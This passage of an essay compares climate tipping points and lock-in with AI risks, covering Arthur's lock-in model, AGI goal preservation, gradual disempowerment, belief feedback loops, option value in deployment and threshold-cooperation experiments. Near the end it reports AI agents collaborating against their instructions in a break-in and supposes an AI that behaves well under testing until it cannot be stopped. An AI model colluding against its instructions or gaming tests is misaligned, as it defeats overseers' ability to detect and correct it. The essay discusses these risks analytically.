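| 5 | steam | 11 | 12 | steam | 1 |
| 6 | petrol | 16 | 9 | petrol | 2 |
| 7 | petrol | 18 | 9 | petrol | 3 |
| 8 | steam | 15 | 14 | petrol | 4 |

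The eighth buyer prefers steam cars but buys a petrol one, and every later buyer also chooses petrol. Petrol's lead of three adds 6 points, while a buyer's own preference is worth only 5. Until one type has a lead of three, each buyer moves the gap up or down by one with equal chance. It takes nine buyers on average for one type to reach that lead. If the seventh buyer had preferred steam, petrol's lead would have fallen to one, and either type could still have won.

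The technology that gets locked in isn't necessarily the better one. Arthur thinks petrol cars gained their decisive advantage over steam cars between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily ahead. He cites engineering studies suggesting that steam might have done as well or better with the same development, though there is no way to confirm this.

Lock-in isn't inevitable. Engineers use the best dam sites first, so hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads and tends to share the market with other sources. Two technologies can also coexist if the benefits of experience run out early enough.

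The market for AI models may not fit Arthur's model of lock-in very well. A company with more customers has more money for training, but open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, and many customers can switch suppliers. Lock-in seems more likely in what develops around AI, such as laws, staffing and habits.

### What it costs to switch

Suppose petrol leads by three and a government wants steam cars to win. People who like petrol cars now value them 11 points more than steam cars, so with a subsidy of 12 points per steam car, every buyer chooses steam. After six subsidised sales, at a total cost of 72 points, steam leads by three and the subsidy can end.

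If the government waits until 20 people have bought cars, petrol leads by 16 sales, and the government has to pay 38 points to each of 19 buyers, or 722 in all. After 100 sales, the cost is about 19,600 points. A subsidy of 10 points after 20 sales would change nobody's choice, because even buyers who like steam would still value a petrol car 27 points more. Arthur concludes that a government with a clear favourite should support it from the start.

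This resembles hysteresis, since undoing the change takes a much bigger push than causing it. But in the car market each sale makes the change harder to reverse, whereas in the simple equation for an ice sheet, the conditions needed for the ice to return stay the same however long it has been gone.

The obstacles are also different: expense and other people's choices. A rule can therefore sometimes overcome them more cheaply than a subsidy. Arthur imagines an island where drivers settle by chance on one side of the road. Paying a single driver to use the other side would cause a crash, but a government can move everyone at once. Sweden did so on 3 September 1967, when it switched traffic from the left to the right.

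A better rival can break the lock-in too. After 100 sales, a petrol car is worth 206 points to the people who like it most. A new kind of car worth 210 points from the start would take the whole market without a subsidy.

### Carbon lock-in

In *Understanding carbon lock-in*, Unruh (2000) argued that industrial economies had become locked into fossil fuels because their technologies and institutions had developed together. He called the combination a "techno-institutional complex". More cars, for example, create demand for more roads and petrol stations, which make cars more useful. Carmakers, oil companies and commuters then have reasons to oppose change.

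Under carbon lock-in, the owner of a worn-out coal plant may build another one because the railway, staff and regulations already suit coal. Emissions can therefore continue beyond those expected from existing power stations, which end when the stations wear out. Unruh thought lock-in could hold back cleaner technologies even when they seemed to make economic sense. In a follow-up article, Unruh (2002) argued that escaping lock-in might require forces from outside the system.

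Some countries have since made a good start on replacing petrol cars. Norway exempted electric cars from heavy purchase taxes, and nearly nine in ten new cars sold there in 2024 were fully electric. Wilson's (2025) talk *Irreversibilities in climate action* treated the falling price gap between electric and petrol cars in Norway as an obvious example of progress that is hard to reverse. The feedback that entrenched petrol cars can also entrench electric ones. Manufacturers' move away from CFCs is another example of lock-in being undone.

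In all of these cases, people who wanted a change still had the power to make one, but the most serious arguments about AI lock-in concern a future in which they might not have that power.

### Goals that don't fade

Past regimes have depended on people, who die, disobey and change their minds. A dictator can write detailed instructions for the next thousand years, but later officials will reinterpret or ignore them.

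*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, could remove this limit. AGI systems could staff an institution without ageing, and their goals would be digital information, which computers can copy exactly and check for errors. If a dispute arose about what the founders meant, the institution could restart an early copy of an AI that understood their intentions and ask it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it would be technically feasible for such an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer, but they don't claim that this will happen.

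Suppose a computer stores one yes-or-no rule without error checking, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a fault reverses it. The rule has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years without a fault, so by the formula for CFCs its lifetime is about 1,000 years.

Suppose the institution keeps three copies, compares them every year and corrects any copy that disagrees with the other two. The rule is lost only if at least two copies fail in the same year. The chance of that is about 3 in a million per year, which gives the rule a lifetime of more than 300,000 years. With five copies, the lifetime is about 100 million years.

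The ozone layer can heal because sunlight gradually destroys CFCs. An institution's goals can also decay over time, but error-checked copying would prevent that. Atmospheric lifetime is therefore a good model for this argument, which doesn't depend on crossing a threshold.

The calculation assumes that faults strike each copy independently. Someone who controlled all five copies could change them together, and a war could destroy the institution along with every copy. The chances of different kinds of failure add up, just as they do for a gas that several processes remove from the air:

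1/τ = 1/τ_copying + 1/τ_overthrow

If an institution has a 1% chance of being overthrown each century, τ_overthrow is about 10,000 years. Even with a copying lifetime of 100 million years, the combined lifetime is just under 10,000 years, so adding more copies hardly lengthens it.

Competition therefore matters much more than storage. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that the institution would need to be able to defend itself, which might be possible if most of the world's military and economic powers agreed to set it up. If several states compete, one with fixed goals could lose to a more adaptable rival, although it could still change its methods. For example, a state permanently devoted to one religion could still adopt new weapons.

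Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, but he named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his discussion of societies that stay stable for billions of years "pretty hand-wavy". That discussion relied partly on informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in*, which Riedel later co-wrote, strengthens the case that an institution could preserve its goals, but it can't show that an institution would ever be free of serious rivals, because that depends on politics.

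### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a lock-in that nobody has to plan. Governments and markets serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people. A state needs workers who pay taxes, officials who carry out its policies and soldiers who obey orders. Even a dictator has to keep enough of these people loyal. If AI could do all of their work, that need would disappear, along with much of the pressure to treat people well.

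Countries that rely on oil revenue are a partial comparison. Their governments depend less on citizens' taxes and tend to be less answerable to citizens. In the United States, by contrast, workers have received around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI replaced most workers, people would lose wages and therefore much of their influence as customers.

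Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why people might fail to stop this even if they foresaw it. A company that insists on human staff may lose business to one that doesn't, and countries face similar pressure from rivals. Students may not train for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves employers more dependent on AI. Companies can also use their growing profits to influence lawmakers and public opinion.

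Remedies can also weaken people's position. A government might tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would protect living standards, but people would then rely on the state for income while the state no longer needed their work or taxes.

In the milder outcome, people are comfortable but have little say. In the worse one, they can't compete with AI systems for land and energy and struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence "effectively irreversible" and say they know of no concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

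Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument includes only feedbacks that make things worse. People also strike, protest and form political movements, and these conflicts could redirect or reverse the process. They might even begin before AI takes many jobs, because people react to what they expect, just as a bank can fail because its customers wrongly expect it to.

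Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance but expect economic and political pressures to overcome it. The two sides therefore disagree about how strong the feedbacks are, which neither measures. If companies' influence had a loop gain of 0.8, for example, each unit they gained would eventually grow to 5. If elections and strikes reduced the gain to 0.5, it would grow only to 2. Resistance could therefore greatly limit the growth of companies' influence without stopping it.

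Norway is a useful test of the comparison with oil states. It was already a democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and its citizens kept control of their government. Strong institutions can apparently survive a large income that doesn't come from citizens' work. But Norway still needs people to run its hospitals and its army, so it can't show what would happen if a state didn't need people at all.

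Carbon lock-in is the closest climate analogy to the AI scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because in both, companies, governments and habits support one another. Kulveit and colleagues identify no threshold, so calling their scenario a tipping point would be an overstatement. It is worse than carbon lock-in in one respect, because people would gradually lose the power to make political choices, while Norwegians could still vote for taxes that favoured electric cars. The scenario resembles the soft point of no return, except that people might still want to change course and be unable to.

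Economists can test the argument. If AI took over a large share of all work and workers still received about 60% of national income, that would be evidence against it.

### Beliefs that return to their source

AI can also affect what people believe, and AI is trained on what people write. Kulveit and colleagues mention "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Journalists and users wrote about it, and their descriptions entered the training data of later models. Some models from other companies now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting.

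Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, ask whether such a loop could entrench false beliefs. In their mathematical model, a group of people estimate an unknown number. Each person takes repeated measurements, which contain random errors, and also consults an AI, which combines everybody's beliefs into its own estimate. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their exaggerated confidence and passes it back to them.

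Let N be the number of participants, including the AI. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. Each time confidence travels from the people to the AI and back, it changes by a factor of

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

With 100 people and weights of 0.09, this is 0.81, so the repeated confidence fades and everyone's estimate approaches the truth. With weights of 0.11, it is 1.21, so confidence in the early estimates grows faster than new measurements arrive, and the group settles on a wrong answer. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations at a factor of 0.9, in which the groups approached the truth, and 15 at 1.1, in which every group settled on a false value.

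The factor works like the loop gain of a climate feedback, and it gives this argument an exact threshold, which the other AI arguments lack. A large group doesn't automatically cross the threshold, because people may give a crowd's opinion less weight than that of a few friends. "False" may also mean only slightly wrong, since the proof shows only that the group misses the true number.

Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible, but their equations allow it to be reversed. Suppose repeated confidence grows by 10% per round trip for 100 round trips, and people then become sceptical enough that it shrinks by 10% per round trip. After about 90 more round trips, it returns to its original size, and new measurements can correct the error. The threshold is the same in both directions, so the model has no hysteresis. In practice, however, people who are very sure of something have little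 reason to become more sceptical about it.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated arguments in ordinary language. They used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. The same model played an expert who could see all of those opinions and summarised them. The four topics included whether population decline is good for future generations. Over 200 rounds, the simulated people consulted the expert and revised their views. On every topic, opinions started out widely spread and ended in a narrow cluster near one extreme.

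This shows that such a loop can produce agreement among copies of a language model. Real people might behave differently because, unlike the simulated people, they talk to one another and encounter new evidence. The model's own biases may also have pushed the simulated people in the same direction, since one model played all of them.

Qiu and colleagues looked for the effect among real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If models learn users' beliefs and repeat them back, variety should fall over time, and the trend should turn downwards when a new version of the model arrives.

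The results were mixed. Variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes that could be tested. A further analysis followed the most active 1% of users, to check that the change didn't come from different people using the site. All six measures pointed towards less variety after new versions, but only two were statistically significant.

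Three version changes are a small sample, and something else may have changed at the same time. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred, and they call for randomised experiments. People's questions to a chatbot are also an imperfect guide to their beliefs. A user who asks only about tax law this month hasn't necessarily narrowed their values. The data justify running those experiments, but they don't show that anyone's beliefs have become locked in.

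Other influences work against the loop. People check facts, and AI can learn from sources that don't depend on its users' opinions. For example, a model that learns mathematics from a program that checks its proofs won't come to accept a false theorem just because it is popular.

### Would slow institutions help?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on the technology. AI may find promising drugs quickly, for instance, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and Narayanan had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

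They value the stability that institutions provide but think institutions need serious reform. They want to ask whether drug testing could be faster, and they criticise people who resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They also want resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, to become central to AI safety.

Reform addresses the concern raised by Kulveit and colleagues more directly than resilience does. A city can recover from a cyberattack and still give its residents no say in how it is run. To keep their influence, citizens would need rules that gave them power even when the government no longer needed their work. Kapoor and colleagues have founded an organisation to study such questions, but so far they offer more of a research programme than a tested solution.

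Their view of the pace of adoption may also be too reassuring if competition forces organisations to adopt AI before they are ready. Organisations that are slow to adopt AI can also be slow to replace it, so a ministry that takes ten years to adopt an AI system may need another ten to replace it.

In Arthur's model, slow adoption doesn't prevent lock-in, because the outcome depends on how many people have chosen rather than how many years have passed. But slow adoption does give people longer to act while switching is easier. If one person buys a car each month, the government has 13 months before the number of points needed to switch rises from 72 to 722, compared with 13 days if one person buys a car each day.

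## How should people act when nobody knows where the threshold is?

A government that knows which kind of car it wants should pay for the switch early, while switching is cheap. Decisions about the climate and AI are harder because nobody knows how far away a threshold is, and people disagree about whether AI has one.

A threshold can affect decisions even when its location is unknown. A government can treat each ton of carbon as slightly raising the chance of crossing it, and charge emitters accordingly. Economists call the damage from one extra ton the social cost of carbon, and a well-known model without tipping points estimated it at $35. Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2015), in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks*, added random shocks to economic growth and an irreversible tipping event that warming makes more likely. Their main estimate was $125. Growth shocks alone gave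 $61, and the new model also assumes that people dislike risk more, so tipping explains only part of the increase. The tipping events in the model are bad rather than catastrophic, so the case for a high carbon price doesn't depend on the most extreme disasters.

Unlike a carbon tax, which a government can adjust a little at a time, publishing a model's weights is all-or-nothing and can't be undone.

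### Deploying now or waiting to learn

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed choices of this kind. In a typical case, a government must decide whether to build on a stretch of wild land. It can preserve the land now and still build there in ten years, but it can't get the wilderness back once it builds.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to deploy an AI system. If the system is safe, deployment yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 30% chance that the system is dangerous, in which case it causes a loss of 50 in the second period instead of yielding 10. The company will know whether the system is dangerous by the start of the second period.

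If the company can undo the deployment, it should go ahead. It gains 10 at once and has a 70% chance of gaining another 10, and it withdraws the system if the news is bad. That is worth 17 on average, while waiting is worth only 7. If the deployment is permanent, it is worth

10 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = 2

and waiting, still worth 7, becomes the better choice.

Now suppose that only deployment can reveal the danger. A company that waits learns nothing about it by the second period. Deploying then would be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50, or −8, so the company would never deploy, and waiting is worth 0.

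| | Deploy now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| The company can undo deployment | 17 | 7 |
| Deployment is permanent, and waiting reveals the danger | 2 | 7 |
| Deployment is permanent, and only deployment reveals the danger | 2 | 0 |

The *option value* is what the company gains from being able to learn before it commits itself. If B is the second-period benefit of deploying, and E means the average over the possible outcomes, then

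option value = E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0)

The first term is the result if the company learns B before deciding, and the second is the result if it must decide using the average. Here they are 7 and 0, so the option value is 7. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that this value is never negative and doesn't depend on anyone disliking risk. He also stresses that waiting has value only if the decision-maker learns from it. The OECD likewise lists uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn as the conditions for this kind of value.

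Analysts have often ignored learning and used averages instead, and Fisher includes himself among them. In the second row of the table, such an analyst would compare 2 with 0 and deploy. If the chance of danger is p, permanent deployment is worth 20 − 60p and waiting is worth 10 − 10p, so waiting is better once p exceeds 20%. An analyst who ignored learning would deploy at any p up to 33%. The mistake therefore matters only when p is between 20% and 33%. Below that range analysts would deploy whether or not they accounted for learning, and above it they would not.

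Often nobody can agree on p, the probability that the system is dangerous. *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* (Cai, 2020) mentions methods for such cases, including one that picks the action with the smallest worst-case regret. A company that permanently deploys a dangerous system gets −40 when it could have had 0, a regret of 40. A company that waits with a safe system misses a benefit of 10, a regret of 10. The method therefore favours waiting, but it would do so even if p were one in a million, which makes it a poor guide to remote risks.

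### Releasing a model in stages

A hosted model corresponds roughly to the first row of the table, and an open-weight model to one of the other two. A staged release tries to let the company learn while it can still stop. Suppose the company first offers the system to a few thousand users on its own servers, which yields 2 in the first period and reveals any danger. The staged release is then worth 2 + 7, or 9, which is more than either a permanent deployment or waiting.

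The advantage depends on how reliably the trial detects danger. If it would miss a real danger one time in five, and the company published the weights whenever nothing went wrong, the trial would be worth 6. Waiting would again be better if it reliably revealed the danger. A small trial could easily miss some dangers, such as misuse by people who first have to remove the safeguards, or effects that appear only when millions of people rely on a system.

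People don't always learn much by waiting, either. *Climate sensitivity* is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Cai notes that the 1979 estimate was 1.5 to 4.5 °C, and that the IPCC gave the same range in 2013. The range didn't narrow substantially until 2021, so a government that had put off all decisions until scientists had a better estimate would have waited more than forty years.

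Similarly, Anthropic's six-week delay in 2026 has option value only if its staff learn something in that time that could change what they do. Waiting can also help if defenders use an adaptation buffer to repair their systems, but this benefit comes from lowering the cost of 50 rather than from learning.

### Delay can also be irreversible

In climate policy, "waiting" usually means continuing to emit, which people can't undo. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) says that people who worry about irreversible climate damage prefer "act, then learn" to "wait and learn". In AI policy, waiting usually means holding a model back, so the same worry favours waiting to release model weights.

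Sunstein also points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time only runs forward. If a government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, nobody can have that oil when it would have been available. Delaying an AI model could be more serious. If the model would have helped researchers find a drug two years sooner, some patients will die during the delay. In the worked example, an extra loss of 6 from delay would reduce the value of waiting from 7 to 1, and the company should deploy at once.

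So "irreversible" doesn't settle which side should win. Sunstein separates two ideas that people often mean by the word. The first is option value, which justifies paying a premium to stay flexible, or, as Sunstein (2018) describes it in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, to freeze the present situation while new information comes in. The second is that some losses, such as the extinction of a species, are different in kind from the loss of money. This doesn't make them infinitely bad, but it makes a figure such as 50 hard to defend. People who argue about losing control of AI may disagree less about the 30% than about whether any number could represent the loss.

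### A game with poker chips

So far the decision has belonged to one company. When several countries or companies have to hold back, each may hope the others will do it instead.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten poker chips for €0.10 each and another ten for €1 each. Every member of the group received €0.05 for each chip bought, whoever bought it. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. The chips stood for cuts in emissions, although nobody told the students that. Before buying, each student proposed a total for the group and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding.

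A fair share is 15 chips, which costs €6. If the others have done their part, a student who doesn't buy the last necessary chip saves €1 and loses €15. Eight of the ten groups reached 150, and in each of the other two, one student bought far less than promised. In another version, the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, and all ten groups succeeded.

The incentives changed when the students knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips. Within that range, each chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each student. Including the usual €0.05 return, an expensive chip is worth €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the ten students together, but it costs the buyer €1. The group would therefore do best to buy all 200 chips, while each student would do better to leave the expensive ones to the others.

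Groups in this version bought an average of 77 chips. Ten more groups, for whom both the threshold and the loss were uncertain, did about as badly. Sixteen of these twenty groups made disaster certain, and the most successful one still had an 80% chance of it. The students' average proposal rose from 152 chips when the threshold was known to 166 when it was uncertain, but 82% then bought fewer chips than they had pledged. When the threshold was known, 98% kept their pledges.

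How much uncertainty is too much? If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of R chips, each chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1/R. A student who expects everyone else to cooperate should buy an expensive chip if

15/R + 0.05 ≥ 1

which means that R can be at most 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this dividing line by comparing five ranges, with ten groups for each.

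| Threshold (chips) | Groups that avoided disaster | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 for certain, and the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | none | 55% |
| 135–165 | none | 46% |
| 100–200 | none, though one group reduced the chance of disaster to 93% | 18% |

Reducing the range of possible thresholds from 100 chips to 20 made students more honest, but no group avoided catastrophe. Reducing it from 20 to 10 made a large difference. Scientists could therefore remove most of the uncertainty about a tipping point without changing how governments behave.

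These games were played only once, but real negotiators meet repeatedly. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes a version with ten rounds, in which players could see one another's contributions. Groups that knew the threshold had a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, and groups facing a very wide range of possible thresholds had a 42% chance. Uncertainty still made disaster much more likely, but cooperation didn't collapse as it had in the games played once.

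### What an AI agreement would need

An agreement to stop short of dangerous AI would be much like the game with an uncertain threshold. If each company believes one more training run only slightly raises the chance of disaster, it has little reason to give up the profit from that run.

The inequality also suggests that the size of the loss matters. With a range of 100 chips, a loss of more than €95 per student would in theory have made cooperation worthwhile. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has reason to hold back even when the threshold is very uncertain, if the others will too, but someone who doubts that the threshold exists has no such reason. The students never had this disagreement, because they knew from the rules that disaster was real and would cost each of them at least €10. For AI, persuading the parties that there is a danger may matter more than finding out where the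 threshold is.

Companies also face a stronger temptation to cheat than the students did. A student who cheated saved a few euros, but a company that trains a better model while its rivals hold back could take their customers. It might also be able to hide the training run.

Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that countries should stop relying on fear of the threshold and create their own penalties. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside the treaty. Once enough countries had joined, staying out cost more than it saved. An AI agreement could similarly restrict sales of advanced chips to countries that didn't join. Such a penalty would work even if nobody ever found the threshold, but the members would have to agree on what to forbid and be able to detect it.

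### Slower recovery as a warning

Some systems give signs that a tipping point is near. The best-known is *critical slowing down*, in which the system recovers more slowly from small shocks. Near the threshold, the stabilising feedbacks only just outweigh the amplifying ones, so the system is pushed back only weakly.

The equation used earlier for an ice sheet, dx/dt = x − x³ + μ, shows this. Its threshold is at μ = 0.385.

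| Push (μ) | Time for a small disturbance to halve | Correlation between readings one unit of time apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 units | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 units | 0.42 |
| 0.38 | 3.7 units | 0.83 |

Researchers can rarely push a real ice sheet or ocean current and time its recovery, but weather disturbs it constantly. If it recovers slowly, each measurement will resemble the one before, as the last column shows. The measurements also vary more widely, because new shocks arrive before the system has recovered from the old ones.

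Both signs can mislead. If the weather becomes more persistent, measurements will resemble one another more even if the system is no closer to a threshold. Changes in instruments can have the same effect. The system can also tip without warning, since at μ = 0.3 a single large shock can tip it while it still recovers fairly quickly from small ones. For a slow system such as an ice sheet, researchers may need centuries of data to see a trend.

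Estimates of when a system will cross a threshold can be imprecise, as with the Atlantic overturning circulation. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used sea temperatures to project that it would collapse between 2025 and 2095. A year later Ben-Yami and colleagues showed that different data and assumptions gave dates from 2050 to 8065.

Even a good warning may not prevent disaster. In the ten-round game, some groups learned halfway through that the threshold lay in a much narrower range than they had thought. A moderately precise warning made no difference, while a very precise one raised the chance of avoiding disaster from 42% to 61%, although with only ten groups in each version this could be due to luck. With the very precise warning, an extra $2 from each player would have made an average group completely safe, but most groups aimed for the middle of the range and accepted the remaining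 risk.

Hurlstone, White and Newell tested a harder case with 750 people in groups of five in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*. Halfway through, some groups learned that they would probably need 150 tokens instead of 100. They gave much more in the second half, but after five rounds at the old pace, the warning came too late for most of them. Only 28% of groups with a moderately precise warning and 36% of those with a very precise one reached 150, compared with 28% of groups that had faced an uncertain threshold around 150 from the start.

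### Does AI give any warning?

In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, a 2026 essay for *TIME*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio calls recent cybersecurity incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control of AI. Later in September, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he described incidents that closely match the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He wants controls on AI like those on nuclear arms, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

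Incidents like these show that agents can work together against their instructions, which some people had considered far-fetched. But they don't measure the distance to a threshold, whereas slower recovery in the equation does. A rising count could be a false alarm, because companies that run ten times as many agents should expect about ten times as many incidents even if each agent is no more dangerous than before.

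A closer equivalent to critical slowing down would be the time people take to notice and correct an AI system's misbehaviour. If that time kept growing while the incidents stayed about the same size, it would suggest that human control was weakening. Companies could measure this today, but they would still have no equation for predicting where the trend leads. Unlike ice, a capable AI system might also recognise a test and behave well until it could no longer be stopped, in which case the measurements would look best just before the failure. Osborne and Barez (2026) argue in *Flying blind into the AI age* that better tools for measuring AI safety are urgently needed.

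Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, wants to pause AI development now. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He says this figure is imprecise and mainly reflects basic disagreements that he expects to last until it is too late to change course.

Cotra (2026) notes in *Science and speculation* that scientists took roughly eighty years to reach anything like a consensus after Svante Arrhenius first estimated the warming from human carbon dioxide emissions in 1896. But Irving thinks people's actions over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome for AI.

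If Irving is right, the usual option-value argument for pausing weakens, because it depends on learning the answer before it is too late. The case for a pause then depends mainly on the odds and the stakes. In the worked example, permanent deployment with a 50% chance of danger is worth −10, so the company should hold back even if it will never learn more. At 10% it is worth 14, so the company would have no reason to wait unless it could learn more. A pause could still have option value if researchers used it to answer smaller questions, such as whether a particular safeguard works.

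### Lines that companies draw for themselves

AI companies already use thresholds that people chose rather than discovered. Their safety frameworks list capabilities at which the companies intend to add safeguards or stop.

The companies chose their own thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set its "critical" line at a model that could produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keep that up for several months. In its policy that year, Anthropic set a line at two years of past progress in one year. Nothing in particular happens to an AI system at either of these speeds, whereas the equation for AI research behaves differently above and below r = 1 whether or not anyone has chosen that value.

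A chosen line has the advantage that everyone can know where it is. In the poker-chip game, most groups succeeded when they knew where the threshold was, and nearly all failed when they didn't. A company can also place the line well short of the suspected danger, prepare its response beforehand, and act before it is sure that a model has reached the line. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed such a line.

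But crossing a chosen line brings no automatic penalty. The students lost €15 whatever they said afterwards, while a company can revise its own framework. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That may be reasonable for one company, but if every company has the same clause, a single such release could allow all the others to relax their requirements. An outside regulator could impose a penalty.

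The line may also be in the wrong place. A model might become dangerous before it reaches any of the listed capabilities, perhaps by combining several lesser ones. Kopp and colleagues complain that people have come to treat 1.5 °C, a chosen line, as a natural one. The same could happen with a capability line, and people might then assume that any model short of it is safe.

### Deadlines and fatalism

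After the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming, many campaigners and politicians began to say the world had twelve years left to act. In 2019 Asayama and colleagues warned against such deadlines in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*. If the date passes without an obvious catastrophe, people may conclude that scientists raised a false alarm. If they believe the deadline has been missed, they may give up, or accept drastic measures such as reflecting sunlight away from the planet. The paper is an argument about politics and did not test these reactions experimentally.

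Later evidence only partly supports the fear of fatalism. The survey experiment that Kopp and colleagues cite found no clear sign of it. In 2024 Vlasceanu and colleagues published a test of eleven messages on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. A deliberately gloomy message increased sharing of climate information the most, by about 12%. But none of the eleven persuaded people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several made them do less. Gloomy messages may therefore do more to spread a warning than to get people to work on the problem.

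The threshold games measure what people do with their own money, but only for about an hour. Hurlstone and colleagues report that people contribute more when there is an uncertain threshold than when there is none. In their own experiment, players who learned halfway through that the target had moved further away contributed more instead of giving up. However, they could still reach the target, and they knew exactly how many rounds remained. Even when groups knew from the start that they needed 150 tokens, three-quarters of everything they had, only 64% succeeded.
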